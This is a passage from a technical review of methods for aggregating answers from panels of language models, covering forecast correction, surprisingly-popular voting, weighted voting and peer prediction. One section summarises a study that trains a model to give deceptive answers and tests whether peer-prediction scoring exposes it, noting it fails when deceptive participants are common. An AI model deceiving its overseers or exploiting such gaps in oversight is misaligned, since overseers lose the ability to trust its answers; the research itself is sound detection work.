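| 4 | 2% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Total variation distance | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | |

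The mix beats both of its ingredients because the model and the base rates err in opposite directions on three of the four options.

Equal weights don't always work this well. The better base rates from the section on scoring (45, 32, 16 and 7%) have an error of 0.05 on their own and 0.08 when mixed equally with the model's forecast. Giving the model a weight of only 0.2 reduces the error to 0.01. The operator can find a good weight by trying several on other questions whose answer shares are known.

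Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė mixed models' forecasts of individual answers with other respondents' answer frequencies, which came from 163 people who had answered the same items. They tested this on the 14 models whose own forecasts were less accurate than the frequencies. By a score based on squared errors, those forecasts were 6 to 55% worse than the frequencies, with a median of 20%. The mixed forecasts ranged from 0.5% worse than the frequencies to 0.9% better.

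Mixing therefore removed nearly all of the loss, but mainly by giving the models' forecasts little weight. The best weights were only 0.05 to 0.25. With a squared-error score, even a useless forecast adds little error at such weights. If a forecast with no extra information is 55% worse than the frequencies, giving it a weight of 0.1 makes the mix only about 0.1² × 55% = 0.55% worse.

For SP on a yes/no question, the appropriate base rate is the average YES share on similar questions, which estimates the implied prior. That average is 94% for the 17 questions like the Philadelphia one, since everyone answers YES on 12 of them and 80% do on the other 5. A panel whose forecasts averaged only 76% on every question would be 18 points below this base rate.

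| Forecast that SP uses | Average forecast of YES | Gap on the 12 | Gap on the 5 | SP correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's own | 76% | +24 | +4 | 12 of 17 |
| Equal mix with the base rate | 85% | +15 | −5 | 17 of 17 |
| Base rate alone | 94% | +6 | −14 | 17 of 17 |

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects forecasts that are too concentrated or too spread out. It raises each share to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to total 100%. A *T* above 1 flattens the forecast, and a *T* below 1 sharpens it. With *T* = 2, the forecast of 70/20/8/2 becomes roughly 49/26/17/8, and its total variation distance from the observed shares falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Unlike mixing, temperature scaling can't correct a share forecast at 0%, because zero to any positive power is zero.

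On an ordered scale, flattening also pulls the average answer toward the middle. If the four options are numbered 1 to 4, the forecast average moves from 1.42 to 1.84, which happens to be closer to the observed average of 1.75. But if a forecast has the right average and too little spread, flattening it usually makes the average wrong.

Abels and colleagues studied this problem in May 2026 with 12 models, 35 World Values Survey questions and ten countries. Sharpening the forecasts made the predicted averages less accurate with every kind of prompt they tried. To change the spread without moving the average, they multiply each scaled share by a second factor:

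new share of option *k* ∝ (old share)^(1/*T*) × e^(β*k*),

where *k* is the option's number on the scale and β is the value that restores the original average. They chose *T* using all the other questions and then applied it to the question they had left out. The spread of the forecasts became much closer to that of people's answers.

This version is useful only if the original average was right. With *T* = 2, it changes the example forecast only slightly, to 69.6/20.9/7.4/2.1. It doesn't change yes/no forecasts at all, because keeping the average the same also keeps the YES share the same. Ordinary temperature scaling does change them. With *T* = 2, it would lower the average Philadelphia forecast from 92% to 77%, and SP would wrongly select YES.

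### A regression from forecasts to observed shares

Kambhatla and colleagues used a more flexible correction in their July 2025 study. They collected forecasts from 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, using stated percentages, repeated single answers and paraphrased prompts. For each combination of survey, model, method and type of prompt, they fitted a regression that turns a forecast share into a corrected share, then rescaled the results to total 100%. They fitted the regressions on 80% of the questions, tuned them on another 10% and tested them on the rest.

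The correction improved agreement with people's answers in 94.8% of the combinations, by an average of 16.3 points. Most of that gain came from single answers, which started out much worse. Across the five main models, the agreement score for stated percentages rose from 80.1 to 85.1 when the prompt didn't name a group. Some forecasts that were already good got worse. On a survey about science and health, for example, the score for Claude 3.5's stated percentages fell from 89.3 to 87.7.

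The corrected scores also suggest that the regression sometimes discarded the model's forecast. On the World Values Survey, nine of the main models' 15 corrected scores were exactly 80.3 when the prompt didn't name a group, though they had ranged from 46.5 to 75.3 before correction. The regression probably returned the same value for every option, which rescaling turns into equal shares. The main results don't include a forecast of equal shares for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement still depended on the models.

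### Which questions to fit the correction on

The operator must fit the correction on questions other than the one SP is deciding. Mixing that question's observed share into the forecasts would shrink the surprise gap without changing its sign, so it could never correct a wrong result. A skew toward the forecaster's own answer has the same effect when it is equally strong in both camps. Fitting the forecasts exactly to the observed share would remove the gap altogether.

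Polling different people on the same question doesn't avoid this, because their answer shares should be about the same. The audit's mixing method would therefore be a mistake for SP, although it was reasonable for predicting individuals' answers. The fitting set should also exclude reworded copies of the question.

A regression can erase the gap even when the operator fits it on other questions. With ideal respondents, the average forecast of YES is 95% on the 12 questions where everyone answers YES and 92% on the 5 where 80% do. A regression fitted to these averages would map 95% to 100% and 92% to 80%, so it would again predict the observed share exactly on a new question of the same kind. This works because the average forecast depends on how many respondents give each answer.

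The solution is to treat each respondent's forecast as a separate data point. Forecasts of 95% are then paired with observed shares that average 95%, and forecasts of 80% with observed shares of 80%, so the regression leaves these ideal forecasts unchanged. To reduce noise, the operator can average the forecasts within each camp, but should keep the camps separate and weight them by size.

### Fine-tuning on survey results

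An operator with thousands of polled questions can train the forecaster itself. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 response distributions, each giving the share of one group of Americans that chose each answer to a question. They trained four base models on the 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. For each question and group, training adjusted the model's probabilities for the answer options to bring them closer to the group's actual answer shares, as measured by KL divergence.

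The table shows the Wasserstein distance for the largest model, Llama-3-70B. It compares the trained model with the best result from prompting alone.

| Test questions | Equal shares | Best prompt | After training | Sampling floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 from other Pew surveys | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| 133 from the General Social Survey | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |

The gains carried over to new questions, a survey by a different institution, and groups missing from the training data. For Llama-2-7B, training closed about 47% of the gap between the untrained model and the sampling floor for groups in the training data, and about 45% for age groups that weren't.

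A quarter of the training data produced 72 to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that it would take 25 times as much data to lower Mistral-7B's error from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice the floor. Putting five similar questions with their answer shares in the prompt did not work as well as training. It left Llama-3-70B with an error of 0.166 on the Pew questions, worse than the best prompt without examples.

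*AlignSurvey* (2025) also reports that a survey-trained model with 7 billion parameters matched people's answer distributions better than general-purpose models did. It is less clear whether to combine surveys. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on two surveys together so that patterns from one might help with the other, but it didn't compare the result with models trained on each survey separately.

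An operator applying this literature to SP should check what each study trained on, because only transfer to new questions or populations is suitable for SP. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of transfer from training on a few answers to the target question.

All of these studies concern people. For a panel of models, the operator would have to create the training data by polling the panel on many other questions. If a panel member also serves as the forecaster, the operator should train a separate copy of it, because training could change the answers it gives as a panel member.

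### Predicting a model judge

Some forecasts are about a single model's verdict rather than a population's answers. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (April 2026) asked 11 models to predict, before answering each question, whether a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions came from five datasets on medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, university subjects and scientific programming.

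One correction was to add a "report card" to the prompt, listing the grade the model had received most often on each dataset, to give the model its base rates in words. Averaged over the datasets, the change in prediction accuracy ranged from −10 to +55 percentage points across models. Llama 3.2 1B gained the most and Llama 3.3 70B gained 37 points, but four models gained at most 2 points or got worse.

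Ashley and colleagues also fine-tuned four small models on the judge's past grades. This changed their average accuracy by between −2 and +52 points, with Llama 3.2 1B again gaining the most. On scientific programming, report cards made six of the 11 models less accurate, possibly because the judge was poor at grading code.

These changes are rough estimates because the uncorrected accuracy comes from one set of questions and the corrected accuracy from another, smaller set. The mathematics dataset has only 30 problems, so its test quarter contains about eight. A model can also become more accurate just by always predicting the most common grade, which gives no information about how the current question differs from others. An operator should compare a report card with that simple rule before relying on the card.

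For a panel, the equivalent would be a short summary of how its members answered earlier questions of the same type. The summary must leave out the current question.

### How large a pilot

Kambhatla and colleagues found that their regression's error usually stopped falling after 1 to 10 examples, each consisting of one group's answer shares on one question. So few examples may be enough to show that forecasts are far too concentrated, but an error of a few points can change SP's result.

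If forecast errors vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average error is 6.3 points with 10 questions, 4 with 25 and 2 with 100. With 10 questions, the 95% interval is about 14 points either side of the average, which is wider than the gap on either the Philadelphia or the Denver question. With 100, it is about 4 points either side.

Adding questions is better than adding respondents. If 80% answer YES, 2,500 independent answers spread over 100 questions give a standard error of about 2.2 points. Spreading the same number over 25 questions gives 4.1 points, because forecast errors differ much more between questions than sampling noise can explain.

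If a pilot has fewer than about 50 questions, I would use it to estimate only one number, such as the average signed error or the mixing weight. A flexible regression fits the noise in a small sample more easily.

### When a correction doesn't transfer

A correction that improves forecasts on average can worsen them for particular groups. The table shows how Kambhatla and colleagues' regression changed the agreement of stated forecasts for four regions, averaged over five models.

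| Region | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| Western Africa | 80.6 | 89.4 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

The regression applied one rule to all regions, so a change that suited the badly forecast regions also altered forecasts that needed less correction.

A correction fitted on opinion surveys may be wrong for factual questions, and one fitted on ordinary questions may be wrong for questions selected because models fail on them. To test for this, the operator can leave out one topic at a time, fit the correction on the rest, and check whether the correction moves the average signed error on the omitted topic closer to zero.

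A new model release also requires a new pilot. In five of the ten product lines that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one on their composite measure, by more than sampling noise could explain. Public opinion changes too, so an old survey can supply outdated base rates even if the model stays the same.

### When the pilot can replace the model

An operator with pilot data should compare the mixed forecast with the base rates alone on questions they didn't use for fitting. If the mixed forecast is no better, the model's forecast is unnecessary. In the audit, none of the 14 mixed forecasts was significantly better than the answer frequencies of other people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the models can't replace a pilot study.

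That was a hard test for the models because the pilot covered the same questions. A model adds more when the available data come from a different group or different questions. In Imam's tests, for example, Claude models started from national answer shares and reduced the error for smaller groups by about a quarter.

For SP, the pilot has to come from other questions, so the model's forecast is useful if it captures how the current question differs from them. In Prelec and colleagues' state capital studies, for example, the implied prior for "true" across questions was about 64%. Among the MIT students, 67% thought that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, so a threshold of 64% would have led SP to the wrong answer. The students' own forecasts of that share averaged 77%, so SP selected the right answer.

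## Aggregating when the stated forecasts cannot be trusted

If corrected forecasts still predict no better than base rates, an operator can stop asking for them or give them less weight. The panel's past answers already show how well one model's answer predicts another's.

### Measured rates instead of stated forecasts

*Beyond Majority Voting* measures these rates over many questions and uses them in place of forecasts. It first shuffles the option labels on every question, so that the right answer is equally likely to be A or B. Its version of SP then works as follows:

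1. For every pair of models, measure how often one gives each option when the other gives each option.
2. On the current question, take model 1 and look up how it usually answers when the other models answer as they just did. Average these rates to get model 1's expected vote.
3. Repeat for every model and add up the expected votes for each option.
4. Subtract the expected votes from the actual votes and select the option with the largest difference.

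The paper's own rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), changes step 2 by looking up the rates for the options that the other models did not choose. If model 2 answered A on a two-option question, ISP uses model 1's answer rates for when model 2 answers B.

This reversal makes more sense as a weighted vote. Define a model's edge as twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a coin-tosser has an edge of 0 and a perfect model has an edge of 1. If two models err independently, they agree with probability (1 + edge₁ × edge₂) / 2. Putting this into the steps above gives, for two options,

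SP weight = 1 − (model's edge × average edge of the other models)

ISP weight = 1 + (model's edge × average edge of the other models).

SP gives less weight to accurate models because their answers are the easiest to predict from the other models' answers, which makes their votes the least surprising. ISP gives accurate models extra weight.

The paper illustrates this with four agents, two of which are always right while the other two toss coins. The formulas give a perfect agent a weight of 2/3 under SP and 4/3 under ISP, and a coin-tosser a weight of 1 under both. A quarter of the time, both coin-tossers are wrong and the vote splits 2–2. SP then picks the coin-tossers' answer, ISP picks the perfect agents' answer, and majority vote breaks the tie at random. Overall, SP is right 75% of the time, majority vote 87.5% and ISP 100%.

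### Optimal Weight

If the operator knows each model's accuracy *x*, a second rule called Optimal Weight applies. On a question with *K* options, it works as follows:

1. Give each model the weight ln[(*K* − 1) × *x* / (1 − *x*)].
2. Add up the weights of the models that chose each option.
3. Select the option with the largest total.

A model that only guesses gets a weight of zero. *Beyond Majority Voting* proves that no other rule using the same answers and accuracies is right more often if the models err independently. When all the models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the best rule is majority vote. The equal-accuracy case includes repeated runs of one model, although such runs seldom err independently.

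The paper simulated 10,000 two-option questions with models that were 60, 70, 80 and 90% accurate. The weights below follow from the formulas above.

| Rule | Weights, from least to most accurate model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SP with measured rates | 0.88, 0.79, 0.72, 0.68 | 79.9% |
| Majority vote | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 85.1% |
| Best single model | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 90.3% |
| ISP | 1.12, 1.21, 1.28, 1.32 | 90.5% |
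| Optimal Weight, accuracies known | 0.41, 0.85, 1.39, 2.20 | 91.4% |

The four voting rules give the same answer whenever at least three models agree. They differ only on 2–2 splits, which make up about 21% of the questions. In these splits, SP always picks the answer given by the pair that includes the weakest model, and ISP always picks the other answer.

ISP's weights stay between 1 and 2 when there are two options, so it can't overturn a majority of more than two thirds, such as the 80% who are wrong in the Philadelphia vote. Its lead over majority vote also shrinks as options are added. With ten options, SP scored 94.4%, majority vote 95.5% and ISP 96.5%.

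### What the theorem leaves out

*Beyond Majority Voting* also proves a general ranking of ISP, majority vote and SP. It defines an option's advantage as its actual votes minus its expected votes, which under majority vote are the same for every option. On average, the right answer's advantage is at least as large under ISP as under majority vote, and at least as large under majority vote as under SP.

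A larger average advantage doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose one rule gives the right answer an advantage of +3 votes on half of the two-option questions and −1 on the rest. Its average advantage is 1, but it is right only half the time. A rule with an advantage of +0.5 on every question has a lower average and is always right. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which rule to follow on a particular question.

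The proof assumes that the order of the options doesn't affect the models' answers, that the measured rates are exact, and that no model is less accurate than guessing. It also assumes that models err independently once the right answer is fixed. An extension lets questions vary in difficulty, but every model must still do at least as well as guessing on the hardest question. That excludes questions like the Philadelphia one, so the theorem covers the cases in which a majority vote needs little correction.

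The theorem also applies SP without its usual input, a stated forecast for each question. A measured rate might show that two models agree on 74% of all questions, but it contains no information specific to the Philadelphia question. A stated forecast can reflect how tempting the wrong answer is on that question. The theorem is a good reason not to run SP on measured rates, but it doesn't show that SP fails with good stated forecasts.

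### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Optimal Weight needs each model's accuracy, and measuring that normally requires an answer key. *Beyond Majority Voting* estimates the accuracies without one in two ways. The first treats ISP's answers as the key and counts how often each model matches them. The second finds the accuracies that best explain how often the models agree with each other.

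Three models and two options are enough to show how the second method works. Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the products of their edges, which are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Model 1's edge is then

√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3.

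These estimates become badly wrong when models share errors. Suppose the accuracies stay the same, but models 2 and 3 make many of the same mistakes and agree 80% of the time. The estimates become 75% for model 1, 97% for model 2 and 82% for model 3. The best model now appears the worst, and model 2's weight (3.6) exceeds the other two combined (2.6), so the weighted vote always matches model 2's answer.

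Small samples also make the estimates unreliable. With 100 questions, the 62% agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 points. If the measured rate were too low by that much, model 1's estimated accuracy would exceed 100%. With 2,000 questions, a rate one standard error too low would raise the estimate only from 90% to 92%.

### Results on UltraFeedback and MMLU

The paper tested its rules on 56,380 questions from UltraFeedback, where models pick the better of two replies, and 109,820 four-option questions from MMLU. The panel below contains GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, all released in 2024. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, also estimates each respondent's error rates without an answer key.

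| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SP with measured rates | 72.3% | 88.3% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% |
| ISP | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Optimal Weight, accuracies estimated | 73.7% | 90.4% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% |

The gains over majority vote are statistically reliable but small, and the 1979 method achieves more than half of them. On MMLU, the best single model beat every aggregation rule, though an operator without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was.

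The choice of models mattered more than the choice of rule. With a weaker model from each family added to make a panel of eight, Optimal Weight scored at most 88.6% on MMLU, less than a plain majority vote of the four stronger models.

*Beyond Majority Voting* also reports results for 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. Majority vote got 17.2% of these right, ISP 18.7% and Optimal Weight 24.8%. At most two models can be right on such a question, so majority vote can be right only by breaking a 2–2 tie correctly. If it breaks ties at random, about a third of the questions must have been 2–2 splits, and Optimal Weight got roughly 72% of those right. The rules do little for the other two thirds, where the wrong answer has more votes. An operator also can't identify this set of 13,886 questions in advance without an answer key.

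Across 16 panels with different mixes of strong and weak models, SP scored lower than majority vote in every panel on MMLU but higher in 15 on UltraFeedback. In theory, SP and ISP break ties in opposite directions, so their scores should differ, yet they were within about 0.1 points of each other in 15 of the UltraFeedback panels. Position bias may explain this. The weaker models often favoured one position, and the measured rates include that bias, so both rules would require more votes for the favoured option. Asking each question with its options in both orders would correct for the bias more directly.

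The largest gain in the study came from a third dataset, in which models predicted whether women in an Indian maternal-health programme would listen to their next recorded message. With one panel of four models, Optimal Weight with fitted accuracies scored 84.3%, against 70.1% for majority vote. It scored exactly 84.3% in all four panels that contained GPT-3.5 and Phi-4, whichever Qwen and Llama models joined them, so the rule was probably just following Phi-4. When the accuracies came from ISP's answers instead, Optimal Weight scored 68.5% with the same panel, worse than majority vote. An operator should therefore compute both sets of weights and be suspicious if they disagree.

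### A separate model as the predictor

Agreement rates require answers that fall into a few categories. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a peer prediction method that also works on long written answers. Peer prediction methods reward a respondent when their answer helps predict other people's answers.

The method scores one model's answer, the source, as follows:

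1. Choose another model's answer to the same question as the target.
2. Have a separate language model, the predictor, compute the probability of the target's text from the question alone.
3. Show the predictor the source's answer and compute the probability again.
4. Score the source by the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first.
5. Repeat with the other answers as targets and average the scores.

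For example, if the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 20% to 50%, the source scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores −0.69. The operator reads the probabilities directly from the predictor, so nobody has to state a forecast.

The idea is that people who solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but those others can't anticipate the right solution. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium if everyone shares a prior, and an approximate equilibrium if priors differ but the pool is large and diverse. The proof doesn't rule out coordinated dishonesty.

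In their main experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well.

Small predictors were often better at exposing deception. Models acting as judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source harms its predictions more.

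There is weaker evidence that the scores can pick the correct answer among honest ones. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the predictor had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The paper attributes these low figures to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome, which can explain at most part of the shortfall. If half of the answers were right and normally distributed scores separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would still be about 0.8.

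Results also varied by subject. Higher average scores went with higher average accuracy in mathematics (correlation 0.80) but with lower average accuracy in general knowledge (−0.56), so the scores may be a poor guide for questions like the one about Philadelphia.

The method can also fail when bad answers are common. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. A smaller predictor did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Honest models that share a misconception could cause the same problem, since their answers help predict each other.

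### Priors from a model's text probabilities

An earlier approach needs only one model. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, scored each candidate answer by

probability of the answer after the question / probability of the answer after a bare question mark.

The denominator serves as the prior, much like the implied prior in the SP rule for many options. Suppose a model gives Amsterdam 50% and The Hague 30% when asked which Dutch city houses the government. If it gives them 60% and 6% without the details of the question, the ratios are 0.83 and 5, so the rule correctly selects The Hague.

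Goel tested the ratio on GPT-2 and Llama 2 models that had not been trained as assistants. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the ratio raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 34% to 58%. Much of that gain came from removing a preference for short answers, since adjusting for length alone raised accuracy to 54%. Across the three Llama 2 models, the ratio beat this adjustment by 4 to 7 percentage points.

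The ratio did badly where the right answer was a stock phrase. In the "misinformation" category, where the correct reply was often "I have no comment", accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. Such a phrase is likely after almost any question, so its prior is high.

TruthfulQA also favours unfamiliar answers by design. Goel noticed that accuracy could rise further when the selection gave even more weight to a low prior and nearly ignored the question. On two ordinary reasoning tests, the ratio mostly improved accuracy or left it unchanged, which is some evidence that it does more than reverse the model's choice. The ratio has so far been tested on old models, and it requires text probabilities that many commercial services don't provide.

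### Forecast accuracy as a sign of expertise

Forecasts can also serve as a test of the respondents. In a 2025 study of people, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, asked which camp was better at predicting the crowd:

1. Ask each person for the probability that a statement is true and for a forecast of the crowd's average probability.
2. Calculate the crowd's actual average.
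3. Average the forecasts separately for people who lean towards "true" and people who lean towards "false".
4. Select the answer of the camp whose average forecast is closer to the actual figure.

In their example, two people lean towards "false" and forecast an average of 55%, while four lean towards "true" and forecast 75%. The actual average is 60%, so the rule selects "false".

They applied the rule to an existing dataset in which 89 people judged whether each US state's largest city is its capital. The rule was wrong on 2 of the 50 statements, compared with 24 for majority vote and 5 to 7 for SP. On 500 science statements, it was about as accurate as the other advanced methods. People who answered correctly tended to forecast better, whether or not the right answer was intuitive.

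Ideal respondents would show the same pattern, because the camp that gives the truth a higher probability also forecasts more accurately. In the Philadelphia example, the NO camp's forecast is exact and the YES camp's is 15 points too high.

However, the rule fails much more easily than SP if respondents' forecasts lean towards their own answers. If each camp's forecast moves a fraction λ of the way towards its own answer, the YES camp's error grows to 15 + 5λ points and the NO camp's to 80λ. The rule switches to the wrong answer once λ exceeds 0.2, while SP still selects the right one.

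Language models pose a further problem because a model can forecast the panel well just by being typical of it. Suppose four of five models share a misconception and forecast that 80% of the panel will give the same wrong answer. The fifth answers correctly but doesn't foresee the others' mistake, and forecasts that only 30% will give the wrong answer. The four models' forecasts are exact, so the rule selects their misconception. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, models likewise seemed better at predicting each other's answers than at answering correctly.

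An operator can use questions with known answers that most models got wrong to test what forecast accuracy measures. If those models forecast the vote better than the models that were right, forecast accuracy measures how typical a model's answers are, and the operator shouldn't use it to choose answers.

### Pivoting away from shared information

Pivoting still uses the stated forecasts but limits their influence. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) addresses numerical estimates, including probabilities. Everyone in a crowd may have read the same news report, and each person may also have private information. Averaging their estimates cancels errors in the private information but not errors in the report.

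The simplest version, minimal pivoting, moves the average estimate away from the average forecast:

adjusted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average forecast of that average).

For example, suppose the shared report suggests 60, the true value is 80, and each person gives equal weight to the report and their private information. In a large crowd, the private information averages 80, so the average estimate is 70. When people forecast that average, they know that others have read the report too, but they must guess others' private information from their own estimate. Their forecasts therefore average ½ × 60 + ½ × 70 = 65. Adding the difference between the average estimate and the average forecast gives an adjusted estimate of 70 + (70 − 65) = 75, which halves the error.

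If people give private information a weight *w*, minimal pivoting removes a fraction *w* of the error and never overshoots. Runs of one model have little private information, so *w* is close to zero and pivoting barely changes their average. Pivoting should help more when the models have different training data or search results.

An error in the average forecast shifts the adjusted estimate by the same number of points. If the forecasts in the example are 5 points too high, the adjustment disappears. If they are 10 points too high, the adjusted estimate is 65, worse than the plain average. On a yes/no question, an error of a few points may still change the answer if the estimate is near 50%. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on state capitals, minimal pivoting made 5 to 7 errors, about the same as SP.

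### Choosing a rule

An operator can choose between these methods with a few checks on questions similar to the ones that matter. Most of the work needs no answer key:

1. Collect answers and forecasts on about 1,000 questions. Work out which answer majority vote, SP (with stated forecasts) and Optimal Weight select on each. If two rules disagree on fewer than 10 questions, their accuracy can't differ by more than a point, so prefer majority vote.
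2. Pick 30 questions at random from those on which SP and majority vote disagree, and look up the right answers. With two options, exactly one rule is right each time. Use SP if it wins at least 21, which coin tosses would do only about 2% of the time. Even then, run the earlier stability check on each answer that matters.
3. If SP fails this test and the panel contains different models, compare Optimal Weight with majority vote in the same way. Use it only if it wins and no model's weight exceeds the sum of the others. If one does, the rule has chosen a single model, and the operator should test that model directly.
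4. With four or more models, estimate each one's accuracy from several different trios. Estimates that differ by more than sampling noise indicate that some models share errors. Consistent estimates are less conclusive, because a misconception common to the whole panel can produce them too.
5. If neither SP nor Optimal Weight passes, use majority vote. This is also the default for repeated runs of one model, where there are no differences in accuracy to exploit.
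6. Look up the answers to another 100 questions chosen at random, including unanimous ones, and measure the chosen rule's accuracy. If it is too low for the task, seek outside verification, such as running the code, consulting a reliable source or asking an expert.

If verifying every answer costs too much, the operator should start with the questions on which the models disagree, where Kohli's panel was wrong more often. The operator should also send the verifier a random sample of unanimous answers, since no aggregation rule can detect a mistake that every model makes.

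Some questions, such as those about distant events, have no answers to look up. For these, the operator can report the majority's answer and its vote share, but shouldn't present that share as the probability that the answer is right.
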